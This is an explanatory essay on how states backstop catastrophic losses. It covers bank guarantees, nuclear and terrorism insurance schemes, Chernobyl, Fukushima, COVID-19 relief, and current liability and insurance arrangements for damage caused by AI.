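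His main complaint was that nobody knew in advance what the Bank would do or on which securities it would lend. Diamond and Dybvig have a similar worry about lenders of last resort. A law that insures deposits binds the state beforehand, while a central bank can decide not to lend, as the Federal Reserve too often did in the early 1930s.

The Bank of England's practice was better than its statements. Research by the economic historian Flandreau shows that free lending on good collateral developed gradually after 1847 and was already routine when *Lombard Street* appeared. The Bank also became less exposed to defaults as its emergency lending grew, which suggests that a careful lender can support a market without taking on much of its risk.

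### Committing future income

Bagehot's Bank helped firms that could offer good security. *Private and Public Supply of Liquidity* (Holmstrom and Tirole, 1996) considers firms that are worth saving but cannot offer enough security to get a loan.

In their model, a firm starts a project and later faces an unexpected cost. It must either pay this cost or abandon the project. Suppose it needs another 40 to finish a project that will then be worth 50. Its managers will work hard only if they keep a stake worth 20, so the firm can promise outsiders no more than 30. Nobody will lend 40 to get back 30, so the firm abandons a project that was worth finishing.

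Firms can protect themselves if such costs strike them at different times. A bank can give every firm a credit line and use the spare funds of firms that don't need them to cover those that do. But if every firm needs another 40 at once, none has spare funds. All the claims that firms can sell are worth only 30 per firm, so the business sector as a whole is short by 10 per firm. Holding shares in one another doesn't help, and neither does a bank, because its assets are claims on the same firms.

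Households in the model have enough money to fill the gap, but they cannot credibly promise it in advance. When the time comes, a household would lose by paying, so it could claim to have nothing, and no private lender has the power to check. A state can inspect people's incomes and jail those who evade tax, so it can sell bonds now and repay them from future taxes. Each firm buys bonds worth 10 at the start and sells them when the cost arrives to reach the 40 it needs.

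The state in this model makes existing resources available to people who could not otherwise reach them, but it creates no new resources. Holmstrom and Tirole add that a state could commit the income of children and people not yet born, which no private contract can do.

The taxes this requires discourage work and investment. Bonds that pay the same in all conditions are also wasteful, since firms need the extra money only in bad times. Holmstrom and Tirole show that the state does better with a promise that is worth more in a severe shock, and they interpret this as a case for active policy. The emergency programmes of 2008 and 2020 fit that description fairly well.

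The argument assumes that, even in the worst case, households still have more than firms need. If the same event ruins households too, the state can still tax them but will collect little.

### Spreading a loss over a population

In 1970 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind proved that if a government divides the risk of a public investment among enough people, the cost of bearing that risk almost disappears.

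For a small risk, the amount a person would pay to be rid of it is roughly ½*a*σ², where σ² is the variance of the possible gain or loss and *a* measures the person's dislike of risk. If *n* people share the risk equally, each faces only 1/*n* of every gain or loss, and the variance for each falls to σ²/*n*². The total cost of risk for all *n* people is then

*n* × ½*a*σ²/*n*² = ½*a*σ²/*n*

which approaches zero as *n* grows.

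Suppose a project will gain or lose $1 billion with equal probability. If 1,000 investors, each with $10 million, share it, each stands to gain or lose $1 million. With a typical textbook value for risk aversion, each would pay about $100,000 to avoid this risk, or $100 million in total. If 100 million taxpayers with incomes of $50,000 share it, each stands to gain or lose $10 and would pay about a fifth of a cent to avoid the risk, or $200,000 in total.

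Sharing a risk among everyone removes the extra burden of uncertainty but does not reduce the expected loss. A government guarantee that will cost $1 billion on average has the same expected cost when everyone shares it.

An ordinary insurer, by contrast, relies on many separate risks that rarely go wrong together. Gardner (1979), in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, quotes Arrow and Lind's explanation that the state's advantage comes from distributing a risk among many people, not from pooling many investments. In principle, then, a state could carry a single enormous risk that no insurer would want.

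Two conditions limit this. First, each person's share must become very small, so the loss must be small compared with national income. A disaster that costs $20,000 per head costs $20,000 per head however many people share it. Second, the loss must be independent of people's other income. If it tends to arrive when incomes are low, the total cost of risk becomes

*ac* + ½*a*σ²/*n*

where *c* is the covariance between the loss and the shortfall in a typical person's income. Adding more taxpayers shrinks the second term and does nothing to the first.

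Foldes and Rees (1977), in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, conclude that the theorem applies only in extremely restricted circumstances. Returns on basic industries and infrastructure usually move with national income, which directly violates the assumption that the two are independent. Taxes can violate it indirectly, because if a government passes on a project's profit or loss by changing the income tax rate, each person's share depends on their income. Foldes and Rees also object that some costs remain concentrated on a small group. Arrow and Lind set this problem aside by assuming that the government fully compensates everyone who loses, which they admitted was unrealistic.

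Some economists reject the idea that states bear risk more cheaply than private firms. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Include Taxpayer Risk In Costs Of Public Sector Projects* (2013) describes a report by Boyer, Gravel and Mokbel, which finds no significant difference between the public and private cost of capital after counting the risk to taxpayers. Lucas's estimates of what the 2008 bailouts cost rest on a similar view. This view seems right for banking crises, because bank losses are largest when taxpayers are losing their jobs. Arrow and Lind's theorem explains why a large country can easily bear the losses from a risky dam or a few failed banks. It explains much less about how states got through 2008, which depended more on their power to calm creditors and borrow against future taxes.

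A state may still help when everyone suffers the same kind of loss. In a model by the economist Shavell, even the best private contracts for sharing risk provide no cover against a flood that hits the whole economy. But government relief can leave people better off when enough of them have suffered losses. The state already collects taxes for public goods such as roads and parks, and after a disaster it can spend some of that money on victims, who need it more.

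States used these powers long before economists modelled them. In *When All Else Fails* (2002), the historian David Moss describes managing risk as one of the main functions of American government and divides the history of this role into three phases. Until about 1900, policy mostly protected businesses, for instance through limited liability and bankruptcy law. From 1900 to 1960, it turned to workers, with accident compensation, unemployment insurance and old-age pensions. After 1960, it extended to consumers and citizens in general, including disaster victims.

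Many of these policies cost the government little. Limited liability moves part of a failed company's loss from its shareholders to its creditors, and the state only has to enforce the rule. Moss also stresses that a state can require everyone to join an insurance program. When insurance is voluntary, people who know they face little risk tend to stay out, which raises the price for everyone else. A state can also make promises about distant or widespread losses that a private insurer could not credibly make, such as paying benefits to millions of workers in a depression. But a state can still manage the risk badly, as the savings and loan collapse showed.

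### Ireland, Iceland and the limits

On the night of 29 September 2008, the Irish government decided to guarantee the deposits and most other debts of six banks for two years. The guarantee covered about €440 billion, more than twice what the country produced in a year. Ministers believed the banks were sound but short of cash. If so, the guarantee should have cost nothing, as in Diamond and Dybvig's model.

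Ireland's bank guarantee slowed the run for a while. But the banks had lent heavily to property developers, and the loans were going bad. The state eventually put about €64 billion into the banks, and public debt rose from around a quarter of GDP in 2007 to about 120% in 2012. Because Ireland used the euro, its government could not create the money it had promised. By November 2010 investors wanted such high interest rates that Ireland turned to the International Monetary Fund, European rescue funds and three other countries for €67.5 billion in loans. Irish taxpayers bore most of the loss, but they could do so gradually only because stronger states lent to Ireland.

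Iceland's three large banks had assets worth around ten times the country's annual output, and much of what they owed was in euros, pounds and dollars. All three collapsed within a few days in October 2008. The central bank could create unlimited krónur but not the foreign currency the banks owed, so the country's main problem was the one Bagehot had raised about foreign payments. The Federal Reserve lent dollars to fourteen other central banks during the crisis, but not to Iceland's.

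The Icelandic government could not have paid its banks' debts, so it chose which creditors would take losses. An emergency law put depositors ahead of other creditors. The government moved domestic deposits into new banks and left most foreign creditors with claims on the old ones. It also restricted the movement of money out of the country and kept the last major restrictions until 2017. Even so, Laeven and Valencia put the fiscal cost as high in Iceland as in Ireland. One reason is that Iceland's central bank had accepted the banks' own bonds as collateral, which Bagehot would probably not have considered good security.

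Britain also had a very large banking system, but it could still borrow. *The Future Financial Landscape*, a 2009 Bank of England speech reprinted in The Hedge Fund Journal, put the government's commitments to its banks at about 60% of GDP, far below the Irish figure. The British state also borrowed in a currency that its own central bank issued.

*Banking on the State* (Alessandri and Haldane, 2009) shows how British banks became such a large risk to the state. For almost a century from 1880, the assets of UK banks equaled about half of GDP. By the start of this century, they exceeded five times GDP. Over roughly the same period, the capital banks held against losses fell by a factor of about five relative to their assets. Support for banks in Britain, the United States and the euro area during the 2007–09 crisis exceeded $14 trillion, almost a quarter of world GDP.

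Alessandri and Haldane argue that kings who failed to repay their loans were the greatest danger to banks for most of history, but that by 2009 banks were perhaps the greatest danger to governments. By then, insuring against default by some G7 governments cost more than insuring against default by McDonald's.

A backstop can make a crisis worse if the body that provides it is too weak. If a government borrows to rescue its banks, investors may begin to doubt that it can repay. Its bonds then fall in price, which hurts the banks because they own many of them. The government's guarantee of the banks is also worth less, so the banks find it harder to borrow and need more help.

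Alessandri and Haldane are better known for a slower process they called the "doom loop". As The Baseline Scenario's *Banking In A State* (2009) describes it, each rescue encourages banks to take more risk, which leads to a larger crisis and a larger rescue.

A government whose debts are in its own currency can in principle always pay them, because its central bank can create the money. Creating money does not remove the loss, however. If the new money makes prices 10% higher than they would otherwise have been, a depositor who gets back 100 can buy only what 91 would have bought. Diamond and Dybvig treat this loss of purchasing power as a tax on everyone who holds money or is owed a fixed sum. They note that people pay it even if prices do not rise, as long as prices would have fallen without the new money.

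Inflation can spread a loss very widely without a vote in parliament on who should pay. It favours borrowers with fixed debts, including the government, at the expense of savers and people on fixed incomes. But it does not reduce the real value of every debt. In Iceland, the króna lost about half its value and inflation reached almost 19% in early 2009. Many Icelanders had mortgages linked to consumer prices or foreign currencies, so their debts grew while their wages bought less.

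### Conditions for a public backstop

A state may need to meet only a few of the conditions below to make a believable guarantee for sound banks, but it needs to meet nearly all of them to take on a large and permanent loss. The first two conditions seem the most likely to fail in the worst AI catastrophes.

1. **Money can make good the loss.** A state can share out a financial loss among taxpayers, but it cannot share out a death or an injury.
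2. **The state still works.** It must be able to collect taxes, enforce the law and issue money that people accept.
3. **Someone outside the loss still has resources.** These could be households, future taxpayers or other countries.
4. **The loss is small compared with the income that the state can tax.** Borrowing allows it to count future income too, as long as lenders expect repayment.
5. **The loss does not come when taxpayers are already poor.** If one event causes both, adding more taxpayers won't remove the cost of the risk.
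6. **The state can supply what creditors or victims need.** A central bank can create its own currency, but not a foreign currency or physical goods.
7. **People believe the promise before they act.** A guarantee that persuades depositors only after they have withdrawn their money comes too late.
8. **Officials can tell a panic from a real loss.** Otherwise a guarantee that they expect to cost nothing may cost as much as Ireland's.
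9. **Someone can limit the risks that protected firms take.** Without this, the losses may outgrow the state's ability to bear them.

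## What has the state paid for in disasters outside finance?

Reactor accidents, terrorist attacks and epidemics kill people, unlike bank failures, and some make land unusable. Governments have agreed in advance to share some of these losses and have paid for others without a plan. The American schemes for nuclear accidents and terrorism are common models for a public AI backstop, although neither has paid for a large disaster. Chernobyl, Fukushima and COVID-19 caused far larger losses than any scheme had allowed for, so they are better evidence of what states do when their arrangements are not enough.

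### Reactor accidents

In the 1950s, American power companies were reluctant to build reactors because a single accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what a reactor's owner can owe the public. At first, private insurers covered $60 million and the federal government promised up to $500 million more. Starting in 1975, Congress replaced the government's coverage for large reactors with charges on the industry.

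Today a pool of private insurers pays first, up to $500 million per site. The average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident causes more damage than the pool covers, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme must contribute. These "retrospective premiums" can reach about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total. With a possible 5% surcharge, the two layers total about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

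No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so the full charge would take more than six years to collect. The U.S. Code's *Title 42* therefore lets the regulator ask Congress to advance the money. Reactor owners must repay the advance with interest, so the industry bears the loss.

Reactor owners owe nothing above the cap. Under the law, Congress will review the accident and do whatever it finds necessary to provide "full and prompt compensation", if need be through a new levy on the owners. But no money is set aside for this, and a future Congress would decide how much is necessary. Victims could not claim on their own insurance either, because all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

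The government does bear nuclear losses directly in some other cases. It would pay up to $16.6 billion for an accident caused by a contractor at a Department of Energy nuclear site.

The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Insurers gave evacuated families cash for living expenses, and some families sent back what they had not spent. The insurers also paid more than 600 people and families for lost wages. They paid about $71 million in all, roughly half of what was available, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

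Critics call the cap a subsidy, because reactor owners do not pay for insurance against the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get money faster and more reliably than they would through ordinary lawsuits. Both seem right. Three Mile Island released little radiation, and no accident has cost more than the first layer of insurance covers. Private insurers have therefore shown that they can handle a small accident, but there is almost no evidence on whether the owners of 95 reactors could finance a large one. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme by 40 years, to the end of 2065.

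### When insurers withdrew

Before 11 September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, bore about two-thirds of this and then began to exclude terrorism from their contracts. Insurers began to exclude it too, because they would have had to carry the risk alone and had no good way to estimate it.

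Construction projects stopped because banks often refused to finance large buildings without terrorism cover, according to Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026). In 2002 a survey by the Real Estate Roundtable, an industry group, found more than $15 billion of delayed or cancelled projects. The group was lobbying for federal help, and the country had just been through a recession, so the figure may overstate the effect of missing insurance. Congress also warned that rents could rise and economic activity could be lost, but it did not measure whether either had happened.

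The American government grounded aviation on September 11, 2001, when it closed the country's airspace after the terrorist attacks. Trout and colleagues attribute the grounding to the collapse of terrorism insurance, but the insurance problem came about a week later. Insurers then gave airlines seven days' notice that they would sharply cut cover for damage that war or terrorism caused to people and property on the ground. Without more cover, many airlines could not legally fly or would have broken the terms of their aircraft leases. The American government and several European ones took over much of the risk within days, and most planes kept flying. This is perhaps the clearest case outside banking of a public promise that prevented further losses at little cost.

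### Terrorism cover in the United States and Britain

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) in November 2002. Commercial property and casualty insurers must offer terrorism cover, though customers may decline it. In return the Treasury shares the losses from a large attack, and it charges no premium in advance. The scheme works in five steps:

1. The Treasury Secretary certifies the attack as terrorism. It must have caused at least $5 million of insured losses, and the attackers must have meant to coerce the public or the government.
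2. Insured losses from certified attacks must exceed $200 million in the year.
3. Each insurer bears a first loss, or retention, equal to 20% of its premiums in the relevant types of insurance in the previous year.
4. Above that, the Treasury pays 80% of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays 20%.
5. Once insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the Treasury nor the insurers owe any more.

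The Treasury must later recover some of its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance across the country. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026), it must recover 140% of the amount by which insured losses, counted only up to about $53.3 billion (the figure for 2025), exceed what insurers have borne themselves.

Suppose an attack hits insurers that together collect $100 billion a year in the relevant premiums, and each uses up its full retention before the Treasury pays. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

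| Insured loss | Insurers pay | Treasury pays | Treasury must recover | Left to policyholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 24 | 16 | 22.4 | 0 |
| 100 | 36 | 64 | 24.2 | 0 |
| 150 | 36 | 64 | 24.2 | 50 |

After the $40 billion attack, the Treasury collects more than it paid. Its payment is in effect a loan, which businesses across the country repay through their premiums. Taxpayers bear a substantial loss only in the last two cases, and even then the Treasury may choose to recover more through a surcharge of up to 3%. In the last case, businesses with valid policies would be left with $50 billion in uncompensated losses.

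The Treasury has never certified an attack or paid anything under the Act. The Federal Insurance Office estimates that insurers earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums between 2003 and 2025. Industry groups say the scheme has cost taxpayers virtually nothing, which is true of cash spending. But by the reasoning Lucas applied to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, a free guarantee has a cost even in years when nobody claims on it.

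TRIA revived the market for terrorism insurance. Cover became widely available and largely affordable, and most businesses now have it. Congress meant the scheme to last three years while private insurers built up capacity, but it has renewed TRIA four times, once after a 12-day lapse in January 2015. GAO, Congress's audit office, expects that ending TRIA could seriously disrupt the market. Congress has instead moved more of the loss to insurers, whose retention rose from 7% of premiums in 2003 to 20% in 2020.

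The current law expires at the end of 2027. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a seven-year extension by 373 votes to 15, according to IA Magazine's *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization*. Hemenway (2026) reported in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* that the Senate passed its own version without opposition on 28 September. Both bills would extend the law to 2034, but they differ on some thresholds, so the chambers still had to agree on one text. The House bill would raise the minimum loss for certification to $10 million. Insurers want a final law by the end of 2026 because they are already negotiating policies that run past 2027.

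Few lawmakers seem to want a smaller federal role. A House amendment would have cut the Treasury's share from 80% to 70% and ordered a study of charging insurers an annual fee. It lost 49 to 2, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*.

The scheme is weakest for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks, which are the most likely to cause very large losses. Many policies exclude them, and the Treasury reimburses only what an insurer has paid. Insurance for injured workers is an important exception, because state laws do not let insurers exclude terrorism. The scheme is also weak for cyberattacks, which may not meet the conditions for certification. In its *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, argues that most cyber incidents are not terrorism and need a separate scheme.

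Britain had faced the same problem almost a decade earlier. After an Irish Republican Army (IRA) bomb devastated part of the City of London in April 1992, reinsurers stopped covering terrorism. In 1993, insurers and the government set up Pool Re, a reinsurer that the insurers own jointly. An insurer bears the first part of a loss, and then Pool Re pays from a fund built up from premiums. If the fund runs out, the Treasury must lend Pool Re whatever it needs, and Pool Re repays the loan from later premiums.

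Unlike TRIA, Pool Re has paid claims, totaling more than £600 million, mostly for IRA bombs in London and Manchester in the 1990s. It has never had to call on the Treasury. It charges before an attack rather than afterwards, so it has several billion pounds in reserve. The British government's guarantee also has no upper limit, whereas the American one is capped at $100 billion.

A terrorist attack in June 2017 exposed a gap in Pool Re's rules. The attackers killed eight people at London Bridge and Borough Market, and police closed the market for more than a week. Many traders lost income but suffered no physical damage, so their terrorism insurance did not pay. Parliament changed the law in 2019 to let Pool Re cover such losses.

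### What the 9/11 fund paid for a death

Eleven days after the attacks, Congress created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund. The same law gave airlines $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, and it capped their liability to victims at their insurance coverage. Families who accepted money from the fund gave up the right to sue the airlines, so the fund protected the industry as well as the bereaved. Taxpayers paid for it, and Congress set no limit on the total.

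Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who ran the fund, had to decide what each family would receive. For a death, he calculated

lost earnings + $250,000 + $100,000 for a spouse and for each dependant − life insurance, pensions and similar payments

The lost earnings depended on the victim's age, income and family. If a victim left a husband and two children, would have provided $1.5 million from her future earnings, and had $400,000 in life insurance, the family would receive $1.5 million + $250,000 + $300,000 − $400,000, or $1.65 million. Feinberg used standard amounts for the $250,000 and $300,000 because he did not try to measure suffering case by case.

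Awards for deaths ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million and averaged about $2 million. Roughly 97% of eligible families took part. The fund paid about $7 billion in total, including $1 billion to injured people.

A banker's family usually received far more than a dishwasher's, because Congress had told Feinberg to count lost earnings. This replaced income the families had lost, but many of them took it as a judgment on what the person had been worth. Feinberg later argued that any future fund should pay the same for every death. He also doubted that Congress should create another one, since the families of people killed in other attacks, such as the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, had received nothing comparable.

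Rescue workers and residents who had breathed the dust continued to develop cancers and lung disease long after the fund closed. Congress reopened the fund in 2011 and later extended it to 2090. The reopened fund has awarded more than $14 billion, about twice as much as the original.

### Chernobyl

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986. The Soviet state owned the plant and, with no private insurer to pay first, paid for everything. It moved about 116,000 people out of the area that year and built a new town for the plant's workers. It sent several hundred thousand soldiers and civilians to clean up, many of whom received high doses of radiation.

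The Soviet Union dissolved less than six years after the Chernobyl disaster. Ukraine, Belarus and Russia inherited the contaminated land and the promises made to the disaster's victims, just as their economies were collapsing. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the three governments, reported in 2005 that Belarus had spent 22% of its national budget on the disaster in 1991. Belarus estimated its total losses over 30 years at $235 billion, many times its annual output. That estimate includes lost output, so it is not comparable with the cost of compensation.

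By the early 2000s, about 7 million people in the three countries were entitled to benefits. The payments were often tiny because inflation had destroyed much of their value and the governments had spread the money over so many people. Other countries paid most of the roughly €1.5 billion cost of the steel shelter that now covers the reactor. A Russian drone badly damaged the shelter in February 2025.

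The state paid for evacuees' new homes, pensions and medical care, but these did not replace the towns they had lost. After 1986, over 200,000 more people had to move, and the Forum found that those who stayed or returned often coped better psychologically than those who had resettled. The authorities also took about 780,000 hectares of farmland out of use, and farmers have since reclaimed some of it.

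About 30 workers and firefighters died within months of the accident. The Chernobyl Forum projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people with the highest exposure, while some estimates for all of Europe are in the tens of thousands. The range is wide because nobody can tell a cancer caused by Chernobyl from any other. A compensation scheme must therefore either pay many people whom the accident did not harm or refuse some whom it did.

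### Fukushima

Japan had planned for a nuclear accident much smaller than the one at Fukushima. Its law made a reactor's owner liable for damage without limit and required financial cover of ¥120 billion per site, then worth about $1.5 billion. Private insurers did not cover earthquakes and tsunamis, so the government had agreed to provide that part of the cover. The tsunami of 11 March 2011 led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. The ¥120 billion was soon far too little, and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), owed much more than it could pay.

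TEPCO would normally have gone bankrupt, but it supplied electricity to the Tokyo region and had to keep the damaged reactors under control. Its bondholders' legal claim also ranked ahead of the victims', so a bankruptcy might have left less for evacuees. Critics argued that the state could have compensated the victims itself and let TEPCO's shareholders and banks take the losses.

The government chose to keep TEPCO in business. In 2011 it created a public body to finance the compensation and gave it special government bonds that it could cash as TEPCO needed money. TEPCO records this cash as income, so paying victims does not make it insolvent. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear companies make yearly payments to the body, which go towards repaying the government. In 2012 the body also bought ¥1 trillion of new TEPCO shares, which gave it just over half of the votes. The old shareholders lost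 most of their money but kept their shares, and the bondholders lost nothing.

Officials raised their estimate of the total cost from about ¥11 trillion in 2013 to ¥21.5 trillion in 2016 and ¥23.4 trillion, or roughly $160 billion, at the end of 2023. The last figure includes ¥9.2 trillion for compensation, ¥8 trillion for dismantling the reactors, and ¥6.2 trillion for cleaning the land and storing the waste. Japan's Board of Audit found that about ¥12 trillion had been spent by March 2022. Dismantling will take decades, and nobody has yet shown how to remove most of the melted fuel, so the estimate may well rise again.

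Electricity customers across Japan pay much of this through their bills. Taxpayers pay the interest on the government's bonds and some of the cost of storing waste. The government hoped to pay for the cleaning by selling its TEPCO shares at a profit, but the share price would have to be well above its highest level in the decade after the accident.

Damage to the public at Fukushima exceeded $90 billion, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The American scheme's limit for an accident at three reactors would be $47.8 billion, and anything beyond that would depend on Congress. Japan's experience also suggests a weakness in charging the whole industry after an accident. By May 2012 every reactor in the country had stopped, so the companies had to contribute while their own plants earned nothing.

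More than 160,000 people left their homes. TEPCO paid many of them ¥100,000 a month for distress and compensated them for lost income and property. Public money also rebuilt roads, schools and town halls. But some towns reopened only after six years or more, and by then many families had settled elsewhere. About 300 square kilometres were still largely closed more than a decade after the accident.

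No one died of acute radiation sickness at Fukushima, but the prefecture's authorities attribute more than 2,300 deaths to the strain of evacuation and its aftermath. Many of the dead were old people whose medical care was interrupted by the move. Some of the 2,300 had fled the earthquake and tsunami rather than the radiation, so the reactors did not cause all of these deaths. The families received compensation, but a better evacuation might have saved some of the people who died.

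### COVID-19

Private insurers paid for little of what American businesses lost to COVID-19. Most policies covered lost income only after physical damage, many excluded viruses, and the courts usually sided with the insurers. There was no equivalent of TRIA for pandemics, so the federal government had to improvise. It provided about $4.6 trillion in relief, more than a fifth of annual GDP, and borrowed most of the money.

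The money replaced lost incomes well. By the Census Bureau's broader measure, which counts taxes and benefits, poverty fell from 11.8% in 2019 to 7.8% in 2021, even though millions of people had lost their jobs. It rose to 12.4% in 2022, after most of the aid had ended.

Support for firms was less well targeted. The government lent small businesses about $800 billion and forgave most of it on the condition that they kept paying their staff. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2022 that only 23% to 34% of the money in 2020 went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Most of the rest went to owners and creditors, including many whose firms would have survived anyway. Officials had no system for directing money to the firms that needed it most, so they could hardly have targeted it better and still acted within weeks.

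The public paid part of the cost through higher prices. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimated that government support may have added about 3 percentage points to American inflation by the end of 2021. They also warned that without that support, the economy might have fallen into deflation and recovered much more slowly.

More than 1.2 million Americans died of COVID-19. Some of the pandemic relief helped keep that number down, for instance by paying for hospitals and vaccines and by letting sick people stay at home. The main federal payment for the deaths themselves was up to $9,000 towards a funeral, more than $3 billion in total. At the 9/11 fund's average of about $2 million, compensation for 1.2 million deaths would have come to $2.4 trillion, more than half of all the relief. The fund's formula would have paid less in practice, because most victims were old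 and had few working years left. Even so, a rich country could easily afford such payments for 3,000 deaths, but for a million deaths they would be one of the largest items in its budget.

Lost schooling falls between lost income and lost life, because money can restore some of it. Congress gave schools about $190 billion. In the 2022 national tests, mathematics scores for 13- and 14-year-olds fell by more than ever before. By spring 2024 the average pupil was still almost half a school year behind the 2019 level in mathematics and reading, according to researchers at Harvard, Stanford and Dartmouth. A related study found that an extra $1,000 per pupil raised mathematics results by about 3% of a year's learning. If that rate held, making up half a year would cost about $17,000 per pupil. Pupils would also have to catch up before leaving school, and most of those who were 17 when the schools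 closed had left before the extra teaching began.

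## Who would pay for AI damage today, and which losses could a government cover?

No government appears to have enacted a backstop for harm caused by AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress prepare one similar to the nuclear scheme. China has announced measures to make AI insurance cheaper and easier for businesses to get, but these are not a promise to pay for a catastrophe.

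Some older backstops would still apply to AI damage. Deposit insurance protects a bank's customers whatever caused the bank to fail. Under TRIA, the Treasury would share the losses from a certified terrorist attack that used AI, but only losses that insurers had paid. The Act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as the rest of a policy, so an insurer that excludes AI damage in general could probably exclude it from terrorism cover too.

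Any other loss falls on the businesses that use AI, the companies that build it, their insurers, or the people it harms.

### Who is liable

Suppose a freight company uses an AI agent to plan its deliveries, and the agent's mistake costs a customer $40 million. The customer sues the freight company, which has assets of $15 million and liability insurance of $10 million. The freight company's contract with the model's developer caps its claim at one year's fees, or $500,000. The customer recovers at most $25.5 million and bears at least $14.5 million of the loss. If the insurance excludes AI damage, the customer bears at least $24.5 million.

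Developers often limit their liability in this way. CSIS describes such limits as shifting risk to the businesses that deploy AI, and from them to consumers.

The customer never agreed to the limit, so it could also sue the developer directly, but it would have to prove that the developer was careless or that the model was defective. Geistfeld writes in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many legal scholars think this will usually be infeasible because AI decisions are so opaque. Mainstream legal theory therefore favours strict liability, under which companies that sell AI pay for the harm it does even if nobody was careless, and insure against the cost. Geistfeld thinks the usual analysis is biased towards this answer. Even a customer that could prove carelessness might lose, because American courts seldom allow negligence claims between strangers for purely financial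 losses, which are most of what an outage causes.

The European Union is moving closer to strict liability. From 9 December 2026, member states must apply a directive that lets people claim compensation for injury or property damage from the maker of defective software, including AI, without proving that the maker was careless. They must still show a defect, although a court may presume one if the technology is too complex for them to prove it. Companies cannot use the directive to recover lost business.

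The Trump administration relies heavily on liability to keep AI safe. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's AI task force told developers to report incidents immediately and remedy all the harm. It did not say what would happen to companies that didn't.

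Legal experts told Eastland that existing laws may be too weak to deal with AI damage. Courts have set few precedents on who pays when an AI agent acts on its own, or on how careful its developer must be. The user's instructions also shape what a model does, so the developer and the user can blame each other. The threat of lawsuits can still make developers more careful before courts settle these questions, but victims cannot count on being compensated.

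Some lawmakers want to reduce developers' liability. A 2026 Illinois bill, which OpenAI supported, would shield frontier developers from claims over disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or caused at least $1 billion of property damage. It would require developers to publish safety reports, and would not protect those that caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The Price-Anderson Act also limits what a nuclear reactor's owner owes, but it makes about $16.3 billion of private money available to victims. Without a similar fund, a liability shield leaves victims to bear the loss.

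### What insurers will pay

Insurers wrote most standard business policies before companies used AI widely, so the policies neither cover nor exclude AI damage explicitly. The industry calls this "silent coverage". Trout and colleagues think most of the risk from AI agents falls under such policies and insurers have not priced it. In one survey they cite, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, believed their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one business in five reported mature rules for governing autonomous agents.

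In September 2026 Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND published a study of the documents that American insurers file with state regulators. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, describes how they sorted insurers into three groups:

- **Insurers that exclude AI losses.** ISO, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions in January 2026 for injury and property damage caused by generative AI. The insurer Berkley filed a far broader exclusion for some policies, which covers any use of AI and even what a company says about its AI.
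- **Insurers that cover them.** Munich Re, for example, insures developers and users against losses from underperforming models, invented answers and bias.
- **Insurers that have taken no position.** This is the largest group. Their customers may well have cover, but they may have to go to court to find out.

The RAND researchers identified the third group by elimination, and they had no data on how many insurers had adopted the ISO exclusions. They also found no policies written solely for AI in filings from the part of the market where regulators review policy wording. Specialist insurers often sell through a less regulated part of the market, so these filings don't include some existing cover.

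CSIS describes insurers pulling back faster. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of these requests by April, according to a news report it cites. The two accounts are compatible, because an insurer with permission to exclude AI losses may not have done so yet. Renewals over the next year or so will show how many insurers use the exclusions.

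Insurers have reason to be cautious because they find it hard to estimate how often AI losses will occur or how large they could be. They also can't easily see which models a customer uses, for what purpose, or with what safeguards. CSIS regards this lack of information as the most basic problem, since an insurer that can't tell careful customers from careless ones can't charge them different prices.

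Insurers can learn little from past cases about the likely cost of an AI agent that shuts down a company's systems. Sixty percent of the 249 lawsuits over generative AI that the RAND researchers examined concerned copyright or how developers had trained their models. Eighty-four percent of 713 publicly reported incidents involved misinformation or deepfakes.

Specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Model developers can get more, but not nearly enough for a disaster. OpenAI arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Asianet Newsable, though Semafor noted that sources disputed the figure. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, one of Trout's co-authors, said that insurers did not yet have enough capacity for model providers.

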